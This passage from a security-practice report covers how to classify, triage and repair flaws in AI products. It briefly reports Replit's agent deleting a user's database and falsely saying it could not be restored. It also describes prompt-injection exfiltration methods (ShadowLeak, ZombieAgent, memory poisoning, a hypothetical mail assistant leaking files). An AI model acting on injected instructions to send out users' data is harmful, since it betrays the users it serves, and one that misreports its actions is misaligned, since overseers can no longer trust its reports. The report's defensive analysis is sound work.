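| 4.1.3.5: an authorised user makes a well-documented or commonly understood change | Should not be a vulnerability | A customer opens the cluster to the internet |
| 4.1.3.6: the maker changes a default to address a vulnerability | Should be a vulnerability | Anyscale changed the default but called the login a new feature |

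The main difficulty is that an attack from the internet requires both a missing login and a dashboard that outsiders can reach. Ray had no login by default. Saglam advises users to check their configurations for a setting that opens the dashboard to every network, which suggests that the exposure often came from a setting added during installation. If a customer added it knowingly, Anyscale can fairly call the result a misconfiguration. If the customer copied it from an official guide, Anyscale is at least partly responsible.

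Overall, the current rules favour treating the missing login as a vulnerability. The sub-rule that best supports Anyscale only permits CNAs to reject a finding, and it requires consistent documentation, which Ray didn't have. A CNA could still defend rejecting the finding, since the rules that favour calling it a vulnerability are only recommendations.

Sub-rule 4.1.3.6 also gives makers a reason to choose their words carefully. If a company describes a safer default as a fix, a CNA will find it hard to deny that there was a vulnerability, but describing the same change as an extra layer of defence leaves the question open.

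### MCP starts a program from a command

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. An application can start a tool, called an MCP server, as a program on the same computer and exchange messages with it through the program's standard input and output (*stdio*). The application starts the server by running a command from its configuration, so anyone who can change that command can run a program of their choice.

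In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a systemic vulnerability in Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP products. OX reported several ways to exploit it. Some products had a web page where a visitor could enter a command. In the programming tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run a command without any action by the user. OX also got a malicious test entry into nine of 11 directories where people look for MCP servers.

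Some of OX's numbers are stronger evidence than others. The 150 million downloads include copies in products that run only fixed commands, and an automated system may download the same library many times. More than 7,000 servers were publicly accessible, but strangers couldn't necessarily choose the commands those servers ran. The estimate of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper limit. The best evidence is that OX ran its own commands on six production platforms, which shows that real companies had made the mistake.

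OX says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected", that the way stdio starts programs was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for sanitising input (checking it before use). VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself has put on the record. Anthropic didn't respond to VentureBeat.

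The Model Context Protocol project's security policy gives a fuller argument. An application and the local server it starts may have the same privileges on the computer. Once started, a malicious server can already run any code, and a malicious application already controls the server's process. The SDK therefore isn't designed to protect either from the other, and the project lists attacks between them as intended behaviour, not vulnerabilities.

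This argument is good but incomplete. Most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and nobody calls that function vulnerable for running the command it receives. An SDK also can't determine from a command whether the user wanted the program. But in many of OX's examples, the attacker is an outsider, not the application or the server, and gets text into the configuration. The project could reply that the application let the outsider's text in, which is true but doesn't help developers avoid the mistake.

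### Whether Anthropic could fix it for everyone

OX proposed that the SDKs run only commands declared in a manifest or on an approved list. It claims that this single change would instantly protect every product that depends on the SDKs.

The protection wouldn't be immediate, because each developer would have to adopt the new SDK version. An approved list of commands might not work reliably. One of the vulnerabilities OX found, in a product called Upsonic, lets an attacker get around such a list by misusing the arguments of permitted commands. Limiting applications to declared commands would be stricter, but it could interfere with products that let users add their own tools.

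Anthropic could still do more without removing the feature. For example, it could require developers to turn on a clearly named option before an SDK accepts a command they didn't write. This wouldn't stop a careless developer, but it would make the danger harder to overlook.

### One flaw in MCP or many in products

OX lists ten affected products with a CVE identifier for each, but it gives the same identifier for Bisheng and Jaaz, so the list has only nine different ones. It rates nine of the ten findings Critical and the one in Upsonic High. When OX published the list, three of the products had patches: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. A blog post, *Anthropic Built an RCE Into MCP and Called It "Expected Behavior"*, adds four CVEs that others had reported in MCP Inspector, LibreChat, WeKnora and Cursor, and blames them all on one design decision. (RCE is remote code execution.)

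Under rule 4.2.14, these products would share a single CVE only if there were no secure way to use MCP.

OX's safety advice tells developers to keep users' input out of the command entirely, or to let users choose only from trusted commands set up beforehand. It also recommends running MCP services in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do. This advice suggests that developers can prevent the attack in their own products, as they can with SQL injection. By contrast, they have no complete defence against prompt injection. Separate CVEs are therefore the right choice, and the patches support this, since three makers fixed their products without a change to the protocol.

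OX could reply with rule 4.2.13, which requires products to share a CVE if the same shared code makes them vulnerable. If that code is in an SDK, every product built on the SDK should have the same CVE. But the rule applies this way only if running the command is a flaw in the SDK, which Anthropic denies.

The number of CVEs therefore doesn't show that MCP itself is vulnerable, though it does suggest that MCP is easy for developers to use unsafely. Rule 4.2.14 doesn't take this into account. Even if a specification had only one secure use and many tempting insecure ones, each vulnerable product would still get its own CVE.

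The MCP project's policy still treats the stdio behaviour as intended, so users have to rely on the makers of individual products for protection.

### Why Ray has the weaker defence

Both makers say that running code is the purpose of the feature, and both are right. The cases differ in how much a protection would restrict legitimate use. Ray with a login still runs any job an authorised user submits, so leaving the login out was never essential to the product. An MCP application that can't run a command can't start a local server, and limiting which commands it can run also limits what legitimate users can do.

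Anyscale could protect every new cluster by changing one default, but existing customers would have to upgrade. Other companies could do the same for their own customers, as Red Hat does by automatically setting up network isolation for any Ray cluster created in its OpenShift AI platform. For MCP, a change to the SDKs would reach many products, but each developer would still have to decide who may configure the commands.

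The makers' warnings also had different audiences. Anyscale warned the people who install Ray, and they could act on the warning by closing off the network. The MCP project's policy is for developers. Someone who installs LiteLLM may never read that policy, and couldn't easily repair LiteLLM if they did. Anthropic's approach works only if the developers between it and the user follow the policy, and OX made more than 30 disclosures to get individual projects to fix the problem.

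Unsafe use of Ray was common enough for criminals to build a business on it. Nobody seems to have published the share of MCP applications that let outsiders influence a command, so it is unclear how common unsafe use of MCP is. OX's evidence of exploitation comes from its own tests, whereas attackers spent more than two years taking over Ray clusters. This difference doesn't show that MCP products are safe, because the attacks on Ray began before the public knew about the flaw.

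Ray's missing login is therefore better described as an insecure default, and it should probably count as a vulnerability under the current rules. MCP's command launching is a design decision with security consequences, and the vulnerabilities are in the products that let outsiders choose the command.

### The mail assistant's maker and "by design"

The mail assistant's maker has a weaker defence than Anyscale. Anyscale could tell customers to keep strangers away from Ray, but a mail assistant has to read mail from strangers, so its maker has to build the boundary between incoming email and the user's files into the product. An outsider also gains new access, since being able to email someone doesn't normally let you read their files.

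Like Anyscale, the maker can separate the feature customers want from the missing protection. Customers want an assistant that fetches web pages, but they don't need one that puts the contents of a private file in a web address because a stranger told it to in an email.

If an administrator can turn web access off, the finders can also argue that leaving it on is an insecure default. The maker could answer under sub-rule 4.1.3.4 that it had clearly documented the danger and customers knew about it. But the maker would have to show that most customers understood that a stranger's email could make the assistant send out their files, and few buyers are likely to know that.

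## Which repair follows from which classification

If the mail assistant's maker accepts that the leak is a vulnerability, an engineer can start on a patch. If the maker calls it a design decision, the repair may remove something customers pay for, so someone with authority over the product has to decide what, if anything, to change.

| | Vulnerability | Design decision with security consequences |
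|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer or engineering team | A product manager or executive who can change what the product does |
| Clock | A deadline set by severity | A date for the decision, then a date for each change or review |
| Evidence needed to close it | A patch, a retest that includes variants of the attack, and an advisory for customers | A recorded choice, and proof that any change works |
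| Typical failure | The patch stops the reported attack but not its close relatives | Someone writes "by design" and nobody decides anything |

Suppose a company gives its engineers seven days to repair a Critical flaw and 30 days for a High one. Those deadlines suit coding errors, because everyone already agrees on what the product was meant to do. A design problem may take months to fix, and engineers who have to close the ticket in 30 days will patch only what they can in that time. But a design problem with no deadline can stay open for years, so the company should set an early date for deciding what to do about it and add some protection in the meantime.

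The person who decides has five main options:

| Option | In the mail assistant | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changed default | Web access stays off until an administrator turns it on | Existing customers keep the old setting |
| New control | The assistant asks the user before each fetch | Users approve every request |
| Narrower feature | The assistant fetches only addresses the user typed | The maker adds exceptions until the limit means little |
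| Documented warning | The manual explains that a stranger's email can make the assistant send out files | Few people read it |
| Risk acceptance | An executive agrees to leave the attack possible until a set date | The date passes and nobody reviews the decision |

These options can overlap. For example, Ray's later token login was a new control that Anyscale at first left off by default. For the mail assistant, a warning alone would achieve little, because customers can't stop strangers from emailing them.

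### A patch that left the design alone

ChatGPT had a flaw much like the mail assistant's. The security company Radware found that an email with nearly invisible instructions could make Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information and writes reports, leak data from the recipient's Gmail inbox. The recipient didn't have to click anything. Radware called the attack ShadowLeak and reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

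Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how OpenAI defended against earlier attacks, which had got ChatGPT to add stolen data to the end of a web address. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing addresses, so it would open them only exactly as received.

OpenAI's new rule against altering web addresses blocked the known method. But Radware found that an attacker could still send an email containing a set of complete addresses and learn private information from which ones ChatGPT opened. This didn't break the rule, because ChatGPT never altered an address.

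Radware reported this variant, ZombieAgent, on 26 September, less than two months after the ShadowLeak patch. Three days later it sent an improved version that it said worked every time. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. When the findings became public in January 2026, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* compared such repairs to a highway guardrail that is built after a small car crashes but doesn't protect larger vehicles.

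OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations. It had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and the connected service afterward. A malicious file could plant instructions in memory, and ChatGPT would follow them in later chats, with access to the user's mail.

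This account comes from Radware, which sells protection for AI agents. Even so, it's a convincing example of a design problem that OpenAI patched as a bug. OpenAI was right to block ShadowLeak quickly, since users needed protection during any redesign. But the patch dealt with how the data left, while the underlying problem was that a stranger's email could influence where ChatGPT connected.

OpenAI's next repair addressed that problem more directly. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links that came from emails, with some exceptions. The restriction depends on who supplied the address, so it covers both attacks.

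A triage team can look for this mistake before it closes a finding by checking how the mail assistant's engineers describe the fix. "The assistant can no longer add file contents to an address" describes one blocked method. If they write "No text in an email can choose which server the assistant contacts", they are describing a blocked effect, and a tester can try to disprove that claim with attacks nobody has reported yet.

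### When "by design" ends the work

The opposite mistake is to treat "by design" as a sufficient response to a report, when that classification only determines who should respond. This happened with Ray, whose users waited more than two years for even an optional login.

Calling prompt injection inherent can have the same effect, as Miessler warned. He mentions signed instructions, which would let a system distinguish its owner's commands from a stranger's text, and hardware that keeps the two separate. The mail assistant's maker could not order either repair today, but a better design may appear, which is a good reason to give every risk acceptance a review date.

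Accepting a risk is sometimes reasonable. For products that rely entirely on the model's judgement, such as one that reads security logs, Thacker advises developers to improve the system prompt, filter the input, train the model better and then accept the remaining risk.

If the mail assistant's maker accepted the risk of the leak, its record could contain:

- **The flaw:** an outsider can obtain a private file by email. The attack worked in 12 of 40 trials, and ten emails would succeed about 97% of the time.
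- **The person:** the name of an executive who has authority over the product and will answer for a breach.
- **The reason:** a redesign will take six months, and customers rely on web access.
- **The compensating controls:** the maker logs every fetch and looks for addresses that contain unusual amounts of text.
- **The review:** a date three months away, or sooner if someone uses the attack, the assistant gains a new tool, or a better defence appears.

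An entry containing only "known limitation of language models" would leave out nearly all of this. A later reader couldn't tell whether anyone had considered the payroll files or what would change the decision.

Even when the record is good, the executive accepts the risk for the company, but customers would lose the files. They can't agree to a risk they don't know about, so the maker should tell them about the attack and how to turn web access off.

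### Limiting what one agent combines

A structural repair changes what an agent is able to do, so it can hold even when the model obeys an attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple guide to such repairs. It concerns three properties:

- The agent processes input that may come from an attacker.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

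Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises developers to give an agent no more than two of three capabilities within a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If an agent needs all three, then at a minimum a person should approve its actions, or the developer should have another reliable way to check them.

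The mail assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' mail, opens private files and fetches web addresses. Meta discusses a similar product, Email-Bot, which an attacker could use to forward the contents of an inbox. Its developer could remove any one of the properties:

| Property removed | How Email-Bot would work | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers and other strangers |
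| Private data | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | Most of the point of a mail assistant |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Replies that go out while the user is busy |

Restricting communication would reduce the mail assistant's usefulness least, because it can summarise an inbox without contacting a stranger's server. Letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders would also be less safe than it looks, because a colleague might forward an attacker's message.

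Meta supports the rule with examples rather than tests. It calls the reduction in severity deterministic, which is fair if ordinary code prevents the agent from having the missing property. That description is too strong if the protection is an approval button, because users may confirm a warning without thinking, as Meta acknowledges. The rule also doesn't prevent lesser harms. An agent that can't communicate externally could still give the user a false summary or recommend a phishing page.

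An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because, if the agent could go back online, a malicious page it read at the start might still get it to send out what it found. ChatGPT's memory restriction failed in a related way, because it blocked one order of events but not the other.

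Meta expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. Companies that want to sell such agents will feel pressure to treat another model as the supervisor. Meta is researching this option, but for now it prefers traditional software limits and human approval.

### Separating reading from acting

A product can keep all three properties if no single model has them at once. The mail assistant's maker could divide the work as follows:

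1. A planning model sees the user's request but no emails. It writes a list of steps, such as "read the inbox, then write a summary".
2. A reading model sees the emails but has no tools, so it can't open files or fetch addresses.
3. Ordinary code carries out the planned steps and no others. It displays the summary as plain text, without loading images or links.

An outsider's email could still make the reading model write a misleading summary. It couldn't make the product open a file, because the planning model never receives the email and the code doesn't follow instructions from the reading model. This protection holds however the email is worded, which no filter can guarantee.

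The drawback is that many useful requests depend on the contents of an email. If a user writes "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the planning model lacks the information it needs to make a plan. "Send Anna the file she wants" is harder still, because the plan is legitimate but the name of the file comes from the email, and someone posing as Anna could ask for the payroll. The code would have to track where each piece of information came from and check with the user whenever text from an email determines which file leaves the company. Users who see that question twenty times a day will probably stop reading it.

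Later changes also have to preserve the separation. If a product team lets the planning model read the summaries so it can suggest follow-up tasks, a stranger's text can reach the planner again, which removes most of the protection.

### A quick fix and a redesign for the mail assistant

As a quick fix, engineers could add code that lets the assistant fetch only addresses the user typed. The rule's wording matters after ZombieAgent. A ban only on addresses the model has built or changed would stop the reported attack, but an outsider could still put ready-made addresses in an email.

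Engineers can test this check without the model by requesting forbidden addresses directly and confirming that the code refuses them, so they don't have to rely on an attack that works 30% of the time. They should still rerun the original attack, in case the data can leave by a route that the check doesn't cover. To show that the attack's success rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 trials with no successes. Users would have to copy a link from an email before the assistant could open it, which is a little less convenient.

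After the quick fix, the assistant can still open private files while it reads strangers' mail. If another team later lets it send calendar invitations, an outsider might again be able to extract a file's contents, this time through an invitation. OWASP's advice to constrain the agent as well as patch the flaw makes sense here.

The redesign would separate planning from reading and give the assistant access to files only when the user's own request calls for it. Whoever runs the product should decide whether to do this, because it affects speed, cost and several features. To close the finding, testers should show that text in an email can't trigger any tool, and the team should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool. If the maker ships the quick fix and postpones the redesign, it should record that as a risk acceptance.

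### Choosing how soon to act

Neither repair has a set date. One way to set one is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision-tree method that OWASP plans to use alongside AIVSS. A rater answers a series of questions, and the answers lead through the tree to an action. A maker and a customer can use different trees because they have different decisions to make.

The CVE Program recommends that AI companies in its pilot add an SSVC analysis to their records where practical, especially because the number of records may grow quickly. CNAs don't commonly provide one yet.

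A simplified tree of this kind, made up for the mail assistant's maker, might look like this:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers already using the flaw? | Block the attack today | Go to the next question |
| Can an attacker cheaply repeat the attack against many users? | Go to the next question | Repair it in a normal release |
| Would a typical victim suffer serious harm? | Repair it ahead of the normal release | Repair it in a normal release |

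No one is known to have used the attack outside the finders' tests. But an outsider could send the email to every user, and many users keep sensitive files, so the maker should repair the flaw ahead of its normal release. The 30% success rate doesn't change this, because sending more emails costs almost nothing. If the maker's logs later showed private files going to a stranger's server, the attack would be known to be in use, and the maker should switch off web access that day even if customers complained.

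A hospital whose assistant can open patient records should turn off web access immediately, while a shop that stores only public price lists could wait for the assistant's maker to fix the problem. The CVSS base score would be the same for both.

The tree also works for either classification, since none of its questions is about what the maker intended. It determines how soon to act, while the classification determines who has to act. Raters could still disagree about what counts as "cheaply" or "serious", as they do about Scope in CVSS. But they could see which answer changed the action, which is hard to tell from a CVSS score of 6.5.

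A decision tree that ends in "repair" doesn't specify which repair to make. The CVE Program suggests several further questions for AI companies to ask about their models, including whether customers could change a setting or add their own control, and whether the real problem is a function that the maker shouldn't have exposed by default. For the mail assistant, the last question could lead the maker to change the default within days, well before the redesign is ready.

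### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union regulation on the security of hardware and software products, limits a maker's choices. Makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of the other duties, including those on secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027.

From that date, makers must sell products with "a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A maker and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. Makers must also repair vulnerabilities "without delay" in relation to the risk, and provide security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible. Once an update is available, they must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and what users should do, but they may delay publication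 until users have had a chance to install the update. The regulation doesn't set a repair deadline for each severity level, so each company has to choose its own.

A company that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act makes it harder for a maker to accept a risk. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission thinks a maker can't justify a remaining risk by citing its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures don't deal with the risk adequately, the maker may have to change the product's design, features or intended purpose. An executive's signature would therefore record who accepted the mail assistant's leak, but wouldn't make the product compliant.

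Warnings have limits too. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, describes a control system whose manual tells customers to use it only in trusted networks, and that warning doesn't replace a login. A maker can rely on a protected environment as part of the product's intended purpose only if that environment is real and documented and the product supports secure use there. The maker of a product like Ray would have to meet that standard if the Act covered the product.

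The reporting clock is much more precise. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Fuller notification, with a first assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available |
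| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Makers file these reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to national response teams. The site doesn't accept automatic submissions yet, so someone has to fill in the form by hand.

A maker counts as aware once its initial assessment shows with reasonable certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw in its product. SCHUTZWERK notes that Germany's cybersecurity agency doesn't count a published exploit as active exploitation if nobody has seen it in use. The 40 trials on the mail assistant therefore wouldn't start the reporting deadline, but logs showing a criminal collecting customers' files probably would. The maker might reply that the leak is by design and so isn't a vulnerability, but that would be legally risky because it also has to report severe incidents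 that affect the product's security.

The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027. The other requirements apply to those products only if the maker substantially modifies them on or after that date. A maker could therefore keep an old insecure default for some time but would still have to report attacks that exploit it.

Many AI products may fall outside the Act. Orrick explains that it covers only software that customers download, install or otherwise receive, so a service they only reach remotely is usually out of scope. But if an installed app needs the maker's own server for one of its functions, the server software counts as part of the product. A mail assistant that runs entirely on a website would probably be exempt, while the same assistant sold as a phone app would probably be covered, including the part on the maker's server that reads the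 mail and fetches the addresses.

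## Writing a report that engineers can reproduce and executives can use

Engineers have to see the attack work before they can repair the mail assistant. An executive choosing between a quick fix and a redesign needs to know what customers could lose, but doesn't need to repeat the attack. Few documents serve both readers well, so writing two from the same facts is usually better.

### What an engineer needs to repeat an attack

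An *attack narrative* explains, step by step, how an attacker gets from a starting position to a harmful effect. The starting position limits who could carry out the attack, since almost anyone can email the user but only a few colleagues can edit the user's files. The narrative should also name the security boundary that the attack crosses, because the system's maker will want to check whether it promised to protect that boundary.

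Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security company attacked Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant, before Perplexity launched it. In every version of the attack, the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. That sentence states what the attacker controlled, what the user did and the observed effect, so a reader can understand the attack before reading any technical detail.

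The numbered steps come next, and each one should include the result the finders observed. Suppose an engineer sends the finders' email to the mail assistant and nothing leaks. The assistant may have ignored the email, or it may have opened the file and then failed to fetch the address. If the report gives the result of each step, the engineer can see where this attempt diverged from the finders' attempt.

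The engineer also needs the exact input. One of the attacks on Comet used a fake system warning with three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and didn't act on it. An engineer who retyped the attack and corrected the spelling might conclude that the report was wrong. But Trail of Bits doesn't say how many times it ran each version, so chance could explain some of the difference. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a one in four chance of failing four times in a row.

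The report should include the number of trials and successes, the product and model versions, the settings, and the tools the assistant could use without approval. Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted product often can't see the version, but can at least record the date and time of each trial.

Logs are better evidence than a model's account of what it did. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore his data. For the mail assistant, the most useful logs are the one showing which tools it used and the one from the outsider's server.

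The report should also give the root cause as something the maker can change, such as the assistant fetching addresses the user didn't supply.

Finally, the engineer needs a test that shows whether the repair works. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe one from a Trail of Bits review in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises encrypted chats on Meta's servers, inside isolated virtual machines that even Meta is not supposed to be able to read. The review found that a machine could start even though a check on its files had failed. After Meta's repair, testing showed that the main service did not start when the check failed.

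### How Microsoft and MITRE describe attacks

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the format it uses to describe attacks. One of their examples is an AI application for processing video:

| Part of the format | Video application |
|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI |
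| Actor | A hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | Scanning for services, exploiting one that is open to the public, gaining more privileges |
| Procedure | Scan the services, make a malicious video file, send it, and watch the response for details of internal resources |
| Weakness | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
| Impact | The attacker gains privileges without permission |

The weakness came from an outdated video component. The application's developers updated it and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

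The actor can also be an ordinary user who means no harm, so a team could use the same format for an accident like Lemkin's deleted database. For both accidents and attacks, the weakness is the hardest part to fill in usefully. In three of Bullwinkel and colleagues' five examples, the weakness is insufficient or improper safety training, which gives an engineer much less information than a numbered weakness in a known component.

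MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under *tactics*, the stages of an attack, such as gaining initial access. Its case studies describe attacks in numbered steps, each labelled with a tactic. In one case study, republished on the site PromptRiskDB, a malicious prompt made an agent gather the details of other people's support tickets and post them in a reply that the researchers could read. The case study labels the gathering "Collection" and the reply "Exfiltration", and names the tool that carried out each step.

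The case studies also distinguish exercises from incidents. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* describes a 14-step attack on a customer service agent that monitors a mailbox. The security company Zenity built the target itself and modelled it on an agent belonging to the consultancy McKinsey. Without the "exercise" label, a hurried reader might think McKinsey had lost data. PromptRiskDB labels a September 2025 case an "incident" because a criminal stole emails from users of an MCP server for Postmark, an email service.

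A consistent format makes the steps easier to reuse. MITRE ATLAS publishes a schema that software can use to check the format of case studies. Since MITRE ATLAS (2021) updated its website, each technique's page has shown examples taken from the steps of case studies. In April 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, reported new ways for outsiders to propose case studies.

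A finder can use the ATLAS labels so that readers can compare the attack with others. An engineer repairing a particular product will still need its settings and the number of trials.

### Why possible harm needs its own heading

The people who found the mail assistant attack might add that a stolen file could contain a password to the company's network, which is possible but untested. If the report describes the theft and the possible break-in in the same paragraph, a reader may rate the attack as if the outsider had entered the network.

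Language models often make this mistake. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 bug bounty reports from Huntr, a platform for reporting flaws in AI software. The vendor and the researcher had agreed on a full CVSS vector for each report during triage. The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and three small open models.

Each model read the full report and gave a score. Some prompts asked only for the score, some asked the model to assess each metric first, and some included a worked example. This made 30 combinations of model and prompt:

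| Result | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity level | 49.58% | 13.33% |
| Score too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Score too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong by two or more levels | 5.0% | 41.6% |

The best accuracy is poor. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17% of the reports, and a simple statistical method based on word counts reached 42.92%. With only 240 reports, accuracy figures near 50% are also uncertain by about six percentage points.

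Feng and colleagues then trained the four smaller models on up to 4,041 other reports. The best model reached 56.25% accuracy, but they had chosen its training settings by checking results on the same 240 reports, so its accuracy on new reports would probably be lower.

They conclude that the models overestimate severity far more often than they underestimate it. This seems true overall, since every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45.4% of reports too high. But one combination scored 47.9% too low, so its errors must have been roughly even. Because the bias varies a great deal, a team that uses a model for triage should measure it for the model and prompt they use.

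The clearest problem was with minor flaws. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because a single plausible line of attack can justify a high score, while a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible. Reports seldom include such evidence. For a triage team, minor flaws would then compete with serious ones for engineers' time.

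Some mistakes were arithmetic errors. Two models gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. A team can avoid them by having the model choose the metric values and ordinary code calculate the score.

### Three confusions behind the high scores

To find out why the models made these errors, Feng and colleagues examined their reasoning on four reports and identified three confusions.

The first distinction is between possible and actual impact. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and added that the attacker could use it to plant access keys. The agreed CVSS vector recorded no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating chose High for confidentiality. I have some sympathy with that rating, since an attacker who can plant a key may well be able to read files soon afterwards. Microsoft's rule for its Windows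 bug bar would also raise the rating if the later steps relied on intended behaviour. The High rating is easier to criticise under CVSS, which leaves out such speculative outcomes.

The second error is to mistake extensive damage for the crossing of a security boundary. The CVSS specification gives the example of a Microsoft Word flaw that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is Unchanged because Word and those files come under the same security authority. All eight models rated it Changed, and GPT-4o's explanation was that the attack crossed from the application into the operating system. A newer model gave the correct rating, but it may have memorized the example from the published specification.

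The third is between an unknown fact and the worst case. The models often noticed that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher score. This is the hardest of the three to call an error, because FIRST asks for the reasonable worst case. For example, if a report doesn't explain how customers use a software library, a rater could reasonably assume an attacker can reach it over a network.

The accuracy figures fit this account. Among flaw types with at least five reports, the models did worst on unrestricted file uploads, with a typical accuracy of 28.6%, and best on access control, at 62.5%. The severity of an upload flaw depends on what the server does with the file, which reports often leave out. But most of these groups contained fewer than 20 reports, and four reports are too few to show how often each confusion occurs.

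### A stricter structure, tried on four reports

Feng and colleagues also designed a report structure that keeps these things apart:

| What the reporter writes | What a rater uses it for |
|---|---|
| The affected component and whose authority it runs under | Scope |
| Where the attacker's input enters and who controls it | Attack Vector, Privileges Required |
| Conditions, such as settings, a login or an action by the victim | Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction |
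| The ability the attacker gains | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
| The effect the test produced | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability |
| Further consequences the reporter claims, in the reporter's words | Not scored |
| Facts the report doesn't establish | Any metric they affect |
| A summary of the evidence, without attack code | Not scored |

They tried the structure on four reports with two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus also had a copy of the CVSS specification and could run code. These are its scores for two of the reports, next to the published ones:

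| Report | Opus, original text | Opus, structured version | Huntr | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an account's email address without a password | 6.1 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Injecting code through a software library | 9.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

In the first case, Opus had reasoned that an attacker who changed the email address could reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed. The structured version brought the score closer to the database's but further from Huntr's, so whether it helped depends on which published score is right. In the second case, the structured version moved Opus's score away from both published scores, because Opus now assumed that an attacker needed local access.

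The wording of the structured version also mattered. An earlier conversion of the first report stated that nobody had claimed a takeover, and Opus gave it only 2.4.

A rater can also read the evidence too literally. Haiku gave the file-overwriting flaw 4.0 because the test had only created a file, and nobody had shown that an existing one could be overwritten. CVSS should measure what an attacker can do with a flaw, but a careful tester often stops at something harmless, so the structure separates the ability gained from the effect observed. For the mail assistant, the ability is to obtain a file that the assistant can open, and the effect is that the contents of one test file reached the finders' server.

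The structure was more clearly useful for exposing missing information. Haiku marked 26 metric values as undetermined across the four structured reports, compared with 10 for the original text. A triage team could ask the reporter about those values. Feng and colleagues also recommend that a person check any High or Critical rating that depends on a chain of consequences, a change of Scope or missing information.

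Four reports are too few to show whether the structure works in general. A model filled in the fields, so the trial also doesn't show how human reporters would use them. Reporters who are paid more for severe flaws would have a reason to exaggerate the ability gained.

The main study has limits too. Its reports date from March 2024 or earlier, come from one platform, and use version 3 of CVSS. The agreed vectors are partly the result of negotiation. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports in the trial.

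Most importantly, the eight models are old, with the newest dating from early 2025. Feng and colleagues say they didn't test the latest models partly because of the cost, and they argue that the stronger models in their set were no more accurate than the weaker ones. That comparison is weak evidence about models released a year or more later. Opus calculated every score correctly, so current models probably no longer make the arithmetic errors. But the imagined account takeover also came from Opus, so a current model can still confuse possible harm with actual harm.

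### What maintainers asked for in July 2026

The people who receive these reports have similar complaints. At the CVE Program's July forum, Stig Palmquist, speaking about the burden on open-source maintainers, said that the length of AI-generated reports can make real flaws harder to assess. He asked for only the detail a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem.

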